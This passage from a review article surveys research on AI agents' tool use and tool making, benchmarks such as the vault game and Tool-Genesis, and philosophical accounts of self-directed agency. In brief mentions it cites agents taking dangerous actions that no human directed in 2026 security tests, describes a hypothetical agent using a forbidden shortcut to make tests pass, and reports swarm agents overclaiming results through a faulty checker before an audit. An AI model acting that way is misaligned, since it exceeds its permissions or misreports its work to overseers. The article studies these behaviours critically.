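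*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained agents that work with images and found little evidence that tools consistently let them solve more problems. Many of their tool calls were on problems they could already solve without tools. An improvement after tool training can therefore come from a new skill, from more reliable use of an old one, or from the tool itself. Telling these causes apart requires testing the model before and after training, with and without the tool.

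### Calling a tool for the wrong reason

An agent may also learn to call a tool merely because something in the question looks familiar. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually require a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually require Python. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like a reference number from a web index, to all the factual questions. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems.

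On simple arithmetic word problems, the agent's web search rate was 40.1% with the web-index tag and 0.9% without it. On harder mathematics, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. Before training, the model hardly ever searched on either kind of problem, with or without the tag. It had learned a habit that worked for factual questions and then applied it to mathematics, where it was useless, much as the chimpanzees kept avoiding a harmless trap.

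The agent did not always learn to call a tool needlessly in response to a cue. When Yang and colleagues put code-like cues on the mathematics problems in training, needless Python calls on factual questions did not rise comparably. The agent's accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics had barely changed. The researchers infer that an agent has to become good at using a tool before a cue can trigger it. When they put code-like cues on the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's apparent meaning matters too. The effect also largely disappeared when no more than 70% of the training examples with the cue required a search.

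These results come from one small model, artificial cues and a single training run for each condition, so they do not show how common such habits are in practice. The claim about competence also rests on a comparison of only two tools. The experiments do establish that a model can use a tool often and successfully while being poor at recognizing when the tool is needed. An agent can make a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a reward for the final answer does little to discourage such searches. For the same reason, the 89% figure for ZeroTIR does not show how many of its programs were necessary.

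Yang and colleagues cut needless searches to 0.3% or less, with no consistent loss of accuracy. They had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each call, and they subtracted half a point for every unnecessary one. But they told the judge to count double-checking as unnecessary, so the same penalty would discourage a model from checking its written solution with a program. Li, Zou and Liu regard such checking as one of the more impressive things their model learned to do.

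## How the discovery and making of tools is measured

If researchers give an agent a calculator and describe what it does, the agent has little left to discover. If the problem can't be solved without the calculator, success doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen it over another method. Most tests of tool use have at least one of these features, so their success rates reveal little about discovery.

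*LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026), named after the site of the earliest documented tool use, presents a test that avoids both. An agent can win with a tool that it has to find and build for itself, or with more work, it can win without one. Nobody tells the agent that the tool exists.

### Splitting success into parts

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues record whether the agent ever holds the parts of the tool, whether it builds the tool, and whether it wins. From these records they calculate four probabilities:

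- C, or curiosity, is the probability that the agent at some point holds all the parts the tool requires.
- R, or recognition, is the probability that it builds the tool, given that it has held the parts.
- E, or efficiency, is the probability that it wins, given that it has built the tool.
- G is the probability that it wins without building the tool, which they call grinding.

Every win happens either with the tool or without it, so the overall success rate S is

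S = P(win and build) + P(win and not build)

The second term is G. The first is the probability of building the tool multiplied by E. Since an agent can't build the tool without holding its parts, the probability of building is C × R. Therefore

S = CRE + G

This follows from the definitions alone, so it is true of any agent. It is useful because two agents can differ in S for quite different reasons. Consider two invented systems:

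| | C | R | E | G | Builds the tool (C × R) | Success (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| System B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

A's success rate is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.24 with the tool plus 0.10 without it, or 0.34 in total. B's is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 0.17 with the tool plus 0.50 without it, or 0.67 in total. B succeeds about twice as often as A, but its recognition is a third as high. About 70% of A's successes involve the tool, compared with about 25% of B's. Someone who saw only the total success rates might well conclude that B was better at discovering tools.

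The equation also shows what ordinary tests leave out. If the tool is required, G is zero and S equals CRE, which still combines three abilities. If researchers give the agent a finished tool and tell it to use it, C and R are both 1, and the test measures only E.

R is called "recognition", but it measures how often agents build the tool. An agent that happens to make the tool by combining parts at random raises R, while one that sees the opportunity but decides it isn't worth the effort lowers it.

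### The vault game

In the main experiment, the agent is in a vault and has to open every locked door. Searching a door takes one action and drops two objects. One is the key to a random door, which may duplicate a key the agent already has. The other is a shard, which comes in two to four types depending on the game. Picking up objects takes no actions, while combining two objects or using an object on a door takes one. Only one pair of shard types combines into a machine, and using the machine on any door produces that door's key.

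The agent also has a limited number of actions. Suppose there are ten doors. The first search always produces a new key, but an agent that lacks only one key has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it with each search. The average number of searches needed to collect all ten keys is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3

Opening the doors takes ten more actions, so grinding takes about 39.3 actions on average. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues multiply this by 1.2 and round down to get a budget of 47 actions. An agent that keeps ten actions for the doors can make 37 searches, which is enough to find every key about 81% of the time.

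An agent that grinds will usually win, but building the machine is safer. Each door then takes two actions, one to produce the key and one to use it, so ten doors take 20. A game with four types of shard has six possible pairs. Even an agent that has to try all six has 21 actions left to find the four types, which is enough about 99% of the time.

The researchers ran 180 games with each of ten models, three of Anthropic's Claude models and seven of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Success, C and E generally rose with model size. But Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters built it less often than the one with 4 billion. In both cases, the difference was in R. In a harder version, the models had to combine the shards in two stages to make the machine. Opus and Sonnet did much worse than Haiku at starting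 the process, but all three were about equally likely to finish it.

This result needs caution because C is partly a by-product of grinding. Every search for a key also produces a shard, so an agent that isn't trying to make tools will often end up with the right pair. If it gets the pair when it already has nearly all the keys, building the machine may no longer save any actions, but not building it still lowers R. It would be fairer to count only the games in which building would still have saved actions.

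The comparison by size is also incomplete. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues left four Qwen models out of their graphs because they built the machine too rarely for a reliable estimate of E. One was the smallest Qwen3.5 model, so the rate of building does not fall steadily with size in that family. The three Claude models come from different releases and probably differ in more than size.

### Hiding what the model already knows

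A model trained on text about the game Minecraft will guess that wood and sticks can be made into something. To keep such knowledge from helping, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give the doors, keys, shards and machine new random names in every game. A name may still have associations for the model, but these should cancel out over many games.

The type of name turned out to matter a great deal. The researchers tried three types on Claude Opus, with 40 games each:

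| Type of name | Example | Games won | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense | skond | 24 | The model invented rules and objects for a fantasy game |
| Random characters | 5GOSZE6r | 0 | The model lost track of what it was holding |
| Single letters | k | 26 | No invented rules or tracking errors |

When the names were nonsense words, the model in one game made up a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault. The researchers used single letters for all their reported results. But wins in the same game fell from 26 to none when only the names changed, so a low score after relabelling may mean that the names were hard to handle, not that the model was bad at discovery.

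Relabelling also removes only the clues in the names. The instructions still describe locked doors and list "combine" among the available commands. These cues could lead a model trained on text about adventure games to try combining whatever it finds.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used relabelling to measure how far an agent relies on familiar tool names. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use tools by imitating examples and another by reinforcement learning, then replaced the tools' names with random identifiers. Both versions became less accurate, but the one trained by imitation lost more accuracy and made many more invalid calls. The test doesn't measure discovery, because the tools' descriptions stayed the same and the agent could still read what each tool did.

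### Do larger models stop looking for tools?

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran a second test to study R by itself. They gave Qwen models a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 tools. The tools had single-letter names and identical, uninformative descriptions, and took no input. The models could try the tools or work out the answer without them.

In fact, every tool returned "no result". The researchers then calculated how often the model would have succeeded if each tool in turn had been the one that worked. For example, a model that tried 3 of 12 tools before answering would have found the working tool in 3 of the 12 cases, and would score 0.25. R is therefore the share of the tools that the model tried. The model could not tell the tools apart before calling them.

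Because the model has the tools from the start and the working one would give the answer at once, C and E are both 1, and the equation reduces to S = R + G. The results for the Qwen3.5 family were:

| Parameters | R | Average tool calls | R when told that exactly one tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.29 | 3.1 | 0.42 |
| 4 billion | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 9 billion | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
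| 27 billion | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Between the smallest and the largest model, R fell from 0.29 to 0.02 while overall success rose from 0.46 to 0.88. G, which is overall success minus R, therefore rose from 0.17 to 0.86.

The researchers think larger models stop looking for tools because they can do the division themselves. The Qwen3.5 results fit this explanation well. The smallest model solved 35 of 180 problems by hand and the largest solved 157, while the number of runs without a tool call rose from 61 to 154.

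The last column of the table also supports the explanation. When the researchers told the largest model that exactly one tool could solve the problem, its average number of calls rose from 0.2 to 5.6 and R rose to 0.60. The model was already able to search but not inclined to, so its low score reflected propensity rather than capability. However, with the hint, the model no longer had to discover for itself that a useful tool existed.

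Older models fit the explanation less well. The Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters had an R of only 0.06, compared with 0.93 for the model with 8 billion. The larger model solved none of its 180 problems by hand, so skill at division can't explain why it ignored the tools. It may have been overconfident, which is how Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues explain similar behaviour in mid-sized models, but they did not measure confidence. They suggest asking models to estimate their chance of success before choosing a method.

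The design of the tools may also have made the more capable models less likely to use them. The tools accepted no numbers as input, so a model that recognised this had reason to doubt that any of them could do long division. The instructions also included a warning about a strict token budget and a direction to act efficiently. A model that gets 87% of the answers right without tools may be making a reasonable choice when it ignores tools whose functions are unexplained.

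The sample was small, with only 3 to 15 runs for each combination of difficulty and number of tools. The 180 runs per model are enough to establish a gap as wide as 0.29 to 0.02, but the smaller differences between neighbouring sizes are less certain. No model in the second test had more than 32 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Reasoning might lead a model to try the tools, or it might improve the model's division so much that it needed them even less. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models would do.

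### Measuring tool making

Researchers built systems that make their own tools well before anyone distinguished deciding to make a tool from being able to make one. One example is Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 proposes a goal, writes a program to achieve it, and, if the program works, saves it in a library for later use.

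Voyager's progress in Minecraft measures how well the whole system works. It gives little evidence about whether GPT-4 would have thought of building a library, because the designers had built that step into the system. GPT-4 also knew Minecraft from its training. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give the example of rotten flesh, which zombies drop. A new player has to find this out, but GPT-4 already knew it, so R was close to 1 from the start.

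*Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, by Cai and colleagues, divided the work between two models. As Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, GPT-4 wrote a reusable tool from a few worked examples, and a weaker model then used it on further problems. The score was the weaker model's accuracy, which is a reasonable test of whether a tool is useful, but a wrong answer could come from an error by either model.

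Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, tried to locate such failures. They give a model a description of what a set of tools should do, without specifying the tools' names or inputs. The model has to design the tools and write the code. The benchmark covers 86 sets containing 508 tools, and scores each set at four levels:

1. Does the program start and list its tools in the required format?
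2. How closely do the tools' names, inputs and descriptions match those of a reference set?
3. Do the tools pass prepared tests, including stricter ones with invalid or extreme inputs?
4. How well does another model, always the same one, complete tasks with these tools compared with the reference tools?

Each model tried the benchmark in two ways. It either wrote everything in one go or worked as an agent that could run its code and fix mistakes for up to ten steps. GPT-5.1 scored as follows:

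| Measure | One go | With testing and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Program runs | 76% | 94% |
| Match with reference tools | 69% | 87% |
| Ordinary tests | 28% | 42% |
| Strict tests | 16% | 25% |
| Success on tasks | 37% | 60% |

Testing and repair helped some models much more than others. With Gemini 3 Flash, the share of programs that ran rose from 14% to 98%, and the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 10% to 58%. Many of the failures on a single attempt were therefore basic faults that a model could fix when given the error.

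The second level has a weakness, since a model may design a good set of tools that differs from the reference. Success on tasks was also much higher than on the strict tests, perhaps because ordinary tasks seldom involve extreme inputs. A tool meant for reuse should pass both. The researchers always asked for tools, so the benchmark measures how well a model makes them, not whether it would make them unprompted.

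### Training one model to make and use tools

Tam and colleagues train a single model to both make and use tools. In half of the training tasks, the model sees four questions with their answers, then writes a Python function for solving problems of that type and a short description of it. A copy of the model then tries to answer 16 new questions with the function, seeing its description but not its code. The model that wrote the function earns more reward when the copy gets more answers right, so a vague description lowers the reward even if the code is good. In the other half of the tasks, the model practises using tools.

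Because the examples are easy and the test questions are hard, a function that only fits the examples scores poorly. After training on 13 types of problem, a model with 4 billion parameters answered about 80% of questions correctly on ten types it had not seen. Without this training, the same model scored 58% when the researchers used a version of Cai and colleagues' method to prompt it to write tools. A model with 30 billion parameters, also without this training, scored 74% with that method.

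The trained model's tools also helped other models. A very small model with 350 million parameters scored 12% on the unseen types without tools and 43% with them. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.5% with the trained model's tools and 71.9% with its own. This is good evidence that the tools contain general solutions, because a tool that worked only for the model that made it would not have helped these models.

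Tam and colleagues credit joint training for the improvement. Their full method scored 78% on the unseen types, while a pair of models trained separately to make and use tools scored 59%. But a model trained only to make tools reached 69%. Joint training reached only 67% when the researchers stopped updating the copy that used the tools, and 68% when they removed a separate reward for the quality of the code and description. So joint training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, which depended on these other parts of the method.

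The training directly rewards tool making, so it is not emergent here. The test on unseen problems measures how well the trained skill transfers, and it transferred well, unlike the hide-and-seek agents' building skills.

### Unusual uses of everyday objects

Other researchers test whether a model can find a new use for a familiar object. People often find this hard because they think of an object only in terms of its normal purpose, a tendency psychologists call functional fixedness. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,683 written problems of this type, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. GPT-4 helped write them, making each problem harder by ruling out the obvious solution and then adding objects that were probably of no use. Human checkers judged 78% of the problems solvable, and 82% of those required an unconventional use of an object.

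On the solvable problems, human judges found that GPT-4 gave an efficient solution 19% of the time and an unworkable one, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks, 38% of the time. On a sample of 323 problems that included unsolvable ones, language models typically gave a correct response 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 65% for a randomly chosen person's answer. People's advantage came mainly from recognizing unsolvable problems. When Tian and colleagues compared several answers per problem, people were on average much better than GPT-4 at this, but slightly worse at finding a workable solution.

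These scores are for models from 2023, and later results are hard to compare with them because researchers have changed the scoring. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to rate how feasible each answer is from 1 to 5. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) asks people to rank answers by novelty and ignore feasibility. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) rates unconventional thinking, feasibility and use of the available objects from 1 to 10. An answer such as the chopsticks could rank high for novelty in the second paper but be rated low for feasibility in the first.

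*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests unusual uses of objects over a longer series of actions. It adapts online escape-room games into 36 text-based settings, where an agent collects objects, applies them to other things and sometimes joins two into a new tool. In one game, the agent has to loosen a rusty zip with soap. An agent receives a hint after 50 actions without progress.

| Player | Hints per game | Actions per game |
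|---|---|---|
| Average person | 4.3 | 258 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to list unsolved problems and consider uses for each tool | 5.0 | 453 |

The shortest possible solution takes about 108 actions on average. Unlike in the vault game, an agent can't escape by ignoring the tools, so G is zero. The extra prompting halved the number of hints GPT-4o needed, so part of its difficulty was keeping track of problems and thinking to try things. These scores are out of date. The games keep their ordinary names, and a newer model may have read solutions to the originals online.

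*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a scene, a goal and a set of objects. The model has to choose both the right object and the part of it that would do the job, such as the tip of a key to open a sealed box. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but the right object and part only 19% of the time. Qwen3-32B did best, with 62% and 26%.

GPT-5.2 produced the tasks by starting from a possible use of an object and inventing a situation that called for it. When given the finished tasks to solve, it chose the expected object and part only 18% of the time. Inventing a problem for a known solution may be much easier than finding the solution. Or many tasks may have other good answers, which the scoring counts as wrong. The researchers tried to remove such tasks, but they relied on a language model to identify them.

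A version with pictures lets a model inspect each object and its parts before answering. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* that even the strongest models scored below 25%. The models often overlooked a relevant object, failed to examine the important part, or relied on a property the picture did not show. In the best case, additional training on how objects' properties relate to their uses more than doubled one open-weight model's score.

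In the broadest recent comparison, *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on 67 text-based tests of creativity. Kimi K2.5 ranked first in problem solving, about one standard deviation above the average model, but was not in the top five in any other area. These scores compare models only with each other. To compare models with people, Beaty and colleagues used five other tasks, one of which was to think of unusual uses for an object. The best person scored higher than the best model, but the scoring rewarded novelty and variety, and nobody tested whether the proposed uses would work.

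## What makes action self-directed

An agent that discovers a tool may still be following someone's instructions, because it can be free to choose its steps but not its goals.

### Steps, subgoals and final goals

Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The agent could direct itself at three levels:

- *Steps.* It decides which files to read and which lines to change. The user named the goal and left the route open.
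- *Subgoals.* It finds that the tests need a database that has stopped working, and sets about repairing the database. Nobody mentioned a database, but repairing it serves the user's goal.
- *Final goal.* It starts translating the program's manual into Welsh, which serves no goal that anyone gave it.

The boundary between steps and subgoals is gradual, since restarting a database may take one command or a whole afternoon. The boundary between subgoals and final goals matters more. A rough test is whether the agent would drop the aim if it stopped serving the larger goal. If the user says the tests no longer need the database, an agent that was repairing it only for the tests should stop. An agent that carries on may have made the repair a goal in itself, though it may also have misread the message.

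Most claims of self-direction in AI systems concern steps and subgoals. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that people gave every earlier system for automating parts of research at least one of five things: a chosen problem, a search space or dataset, an objective that a program could score, a fixed stopping point, or corrections to the science. Kosmos, for example, works for twelve hours at a time, reading about 1,500 papers and writing about 42,000 lines of code, but people give it the data and the objective.

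In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, then unproved, says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The model made every mathematical choice. It began with more than 600 ideas, directed the work of about sixty subagents (agents that another agent starts), and proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. The model had a great deal of freedom over steps and subgoals, but the staff member chose the target.

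Some definitions of agency assume that the goal is supplied. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) remarks that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans. Its definition of "functional agency" requires, among other things, that a system can specify actions toward a given objective, which it can do without choosing a final goal.

### Autonomy, initiative and disobedience

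Several other terms overlap with self-direction:

- Autonomy, as engineers use the word, is acting without supervision.
- Agency is whatever makes something an agent, which is a matter of dispute.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains behaviour.
- Initiative is starting something without a prompt at that moment.
- Disobedience is acting against an instruction.

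A chess program is highly goal-directed but does not choose its goal. An agent that restarts a failed server at three in the morning shows initiative, even if someone told it to watch the server. An agent can disobey only if it has been given an instruction, so the agent that translates the manual has disobeyed only if someone told it to stick to the tests. An agent can also disobey while pursuing the goal it was given, for instance by using a forbidden shortcut to make the tests pass. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that OpenAI said agents in its July 2026 security tests had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". This established some self-direction, but not at which level.

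### Four accounts of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the most permissive account in *True Believers* (1981), starting from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from its material and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

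An intentional system is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Any such system qualifies "whatever its innards", according to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). Dennett argues that belief is objective, but that one can discern it only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it predicts.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) places great weight on a system's internal organization. It requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), to be an active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and to regulate that interaction by its own norms (normativity). A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person but follow no norm, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms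 her kitten, she satisfies the kitten's need, but she does the warming, so it is not the kitten's action.

In their full definition, a system is an agent for a particular interaction with its environment if and only if:

1. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each of which would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment.
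2. It alters the constraints on the interaction in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes.

Barandiaran and colleagues call such a network autonomous, from the Greek for "self" and "law", so their "autonomy" has little to do with the absence of a supervisor. The definition does not require life. But they conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else fixed, which seems to exclude the hiders.

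Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for a causal test. Agents, on their account, are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They illustrate it with a mouse on ice. The mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Its chances of getting the cheese are

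going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse moves the way it chose only a quarter of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, because it distinguishes what a system tries to bring about from what it merely causes.

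Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, but argue that nobody can measure it without first fixing a frame of reference. A frame has four parts:

1. a boundary between the agent and its environment
2. a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
3. a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones
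4. a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

The third condition is needed because almost any behavior is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock could be described as having the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ sharply when applied to particular systems, including some that their authors did not discuss:

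| Account | Thermostat | Trained hider | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, in a modest way | Yes | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its designers | Only together with its training | Yes, if it adapts when its tools change |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

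Kenton and colleagues argue that the thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. A language-model agent may be an exception. Its weights are also fixed after training, but it can change its plan within a session if an error message shows that a command now does something else.

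The second row's verdict on language models comes from *Transforming Agency* by Barandiaran and Almendros (2024). They conclude that a language model is not a product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and is only partly a source of its interactions. They describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks". They don't take this to mean that such systems are harmless or unimportant.

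The deepest disagreement is over who draws the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition requires the agent to draw it. Abel and colleagues take their conditions largely from that definition, but argue that an observer can nearly always draw the boundary in several reasonable places. Barandiaran and colleagues had argued that if an agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This is a reason to doubt that every boundary comes from outside, but it helps little with software, which has no membrane.

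*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This objection seems too quick, because speed is also relative to a frame, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. A more serious difficulty is that Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary while leaving open that some frames predict behaviour better than others. Their conclusion covers every system, but it rests partly on the weaker claims that goal-directedness depends on an arbitrary reference point in nearly all cases and that many systems count as adaptive in one frame and not in another. These claims leave room for a system, perhaps a container of gas, that is not an agent under any frame worth using. Still, their argument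 gives a good reason to state the boundary whenever one claims that an AI system directed itself.

### Agents built to set their own goals

Some researchers build agents to choose their own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair

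g = (z, R)

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. An agent that merely collects a bonus for novelty, like the curious agents that Baker and colleagues compared with the hiders, is not autotelic, because it does not represent any goal.

Imagine a simulated arm and a block on a table divided into 100 squares. An autotelic agent could practise like this:

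1. It observes the table and picks a target square for the block, say the far corner.
2. It acts, using a policy that takes both the situation and the target as input.
3. The function R compares the result with the target. The block has stopped in the middle, so the reward is 0.
4. The agent reinterprets the attempt as if the target had been the middle, in which case the same moves succeeded. It can therefore learn from a failure.
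5. It updates its policy and picks another target.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it only picks its own goals. The designers of simple autotelic agents specify how to describe goals, which goals are possible, and how to judge success, while more advanced agents learn these too. The agent in the example can choose any square, but it can't decide to build a tower. Picking goals still lets an agent make its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones, as Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) point out in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*.

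Whether an agent is autotelic can depend entirely on where one draws its boundary. At the start of each training episode, a mechanism in a system called Agent57 selects how to balance the task reward against a reward for exploring. Agent57's makers treated this mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues note that counting it as part of the agent makes Agent57 autotelic, without any change to the code. One could redraw the boundary in the same way for XLand, where a generator outside the agent set the agent's goals.

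### Are the goals the agent's own?

A sceptic can argue that a designer's reward for novelty leaves the agent with no goals of its own:

1. A goal is an agent's own only if it originates with the agent.
2. The agent picks each goal because it promises novelty, which the agent's reward favours.
3. A designer chose that reward, and usually the range of possible goals too.
4. If an agent picks a goal because of someone else's choice, the goal originates with that other person.
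5. Therefore the goals are not the agent's own.

The usual reply is that human goals also have outside causes. Colas and colleagues mention that the human drive to acquire skills evolved, and parents and friends influence what a person goes on to want. Someone who takes up climbing because their friends climb still has a goal of their own. If premises 1 and 4 rule out the agent's goals, they also rule out many human goals.

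Parents shape their children's goals on purpose, so the sceptic needs more than the fact that a designer, unlike evolution, intended the agent's goals. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a better argument. They accept that some norms, such as social ones, begin outside the individual, but once the individual internalises them, succeeding or failing at them has consequences for that individual. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. The block-moving agent maintains nothing, and its continued existence does not depend on where the block ends up. On this view, outside causes alone would not disqualify the agent's goals, but they are not its own because nothing is at stake for it.

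Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an agent must have a stake in a goal to own it, and Dennett's account does not require one. To describe behaviour, it is enough to distinguish selecting a goal from originating it. Self-directed action requires only selection, and the autotelic agent selects its goals from a range, and by a standard, that its designer fixed. It reaches the third level in a limited sense. During one attempt, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the chosen square, so that goal is final. Over many attempts, it will drop squares that have become familiar, and each goal begins to look like a means to novelty. An agent that could also revise the standard would have a stronger claim to choosing its final goals.

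### Hard cases

A thermostat is not self-directed at any of the three levels. Its designer fixed a single response to each temperature, and its user sets the target temperature. Dennett may be right that its behavior can usefully be predicted from what it "believes" about the room, but a system can be predictable in that way without having any choice.

A program that copies files to a backup disk at two every morning is autonomous in the engineer's sense, because it runs without supervision, but it is no more self-directed than a thermostat. As with Dennett's alarm clock, we can predict everything it does from the design stance, which assumes only that it works as designed, so attributing goals to it explains nothing more.

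A hider that locks a ramp is harder to classify. The researchers set its final goal through the reward but did not specify ramp-locking. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, this subgoal belongs to the hider and its training process together, although it looks like the hider's own choice. If someone changed the simulation so that locking a ramp moved it next to the shelter, the trained hider would probably go on locking ramps, but further training would remove the habit. The hider by itself selects steps, such as which ramp to drag first in a given room.

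Agents can also get goals from each other. If a lead agent tells a subagent to check a proof, the subagent has received an instruction, even though it came from software. But if the lead agent thought of the check itself, the group as a whole has chosen a subgoal that no person named. Both descriptions are correct, the first for the subagent and the second for the group. An agent that reads about another agent's goal and adopts it without being told to has selected that goal, even though it did not invent it. The agents in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) are an intermediate case, because each picks its own goal but they exchange messages to coordinate their choices.

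### The research swarms

Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, gave groups of agents about as much freedom as anyone has reported. They supplied a scope, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make real, correct and useful progress without stopping. In one prompt, they told the agents that a publishable result "is a milestone, not a stopping point". The scopes ranged from a single topic, quantum interior-point methods for sparse problems, to a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers). The researchers supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

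Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on one machine, through subscriptions costing $800 a month. The runs involved thousands of subagents. By 25 September 2026, after a few weeks, they had produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas, including 22 complete drafts, and eight proposals for laboratory programmes in catalysis. The researchers had checked only part of this material and found no major scientific error in that part. They estimate that one person would need more than seven months to review all 53 items, at three working days each.

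The agents clearly chose their own steps, including substantial subgoals. In one run they decided to build software that certifies lower bounds for optimisation problems, and reported success on 269 of 289 test models. Other agents later audited the software and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the software and eventually certified 203 models. Nobody had suggested building the software, but the audit was less self-directed because the prompts asked for independent review and the correction of any errors.

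Gusev and Bernal Neira write that "no one directed" the work. That is a fair description of the science, but people directed much of what surrounded it. They set the priorities, such as valuing importance and usefulness over the number of results, and decided when the agents should write papers and on which of the agents' candidate topics. They also started and restarted the sessions, so people were partly responsible for the agents' persistence.

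The agents chose goals when they picked research problems, as a human scientist does, but those goals were subgoals of the instruction to make new and useful progress in a field. An agent following the prompts would have to abandon a problem on learning that someone had already solved it, while a person who loved the problem for its own sake might keep working on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the agents a scope in every run, so the experiment provides no evidence of what the agents would have pursued with the same machine and no instructions.

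## How self-directed action is detected and measured

When an agent takes an unexpected action, it may be pursuing a goal, following its instructions, or copying its training text or another agent. The test may also have blocked the usual ways of doing the task. Several of these explanations have some support for the agents' actions in AISI's security tests of July 2026.

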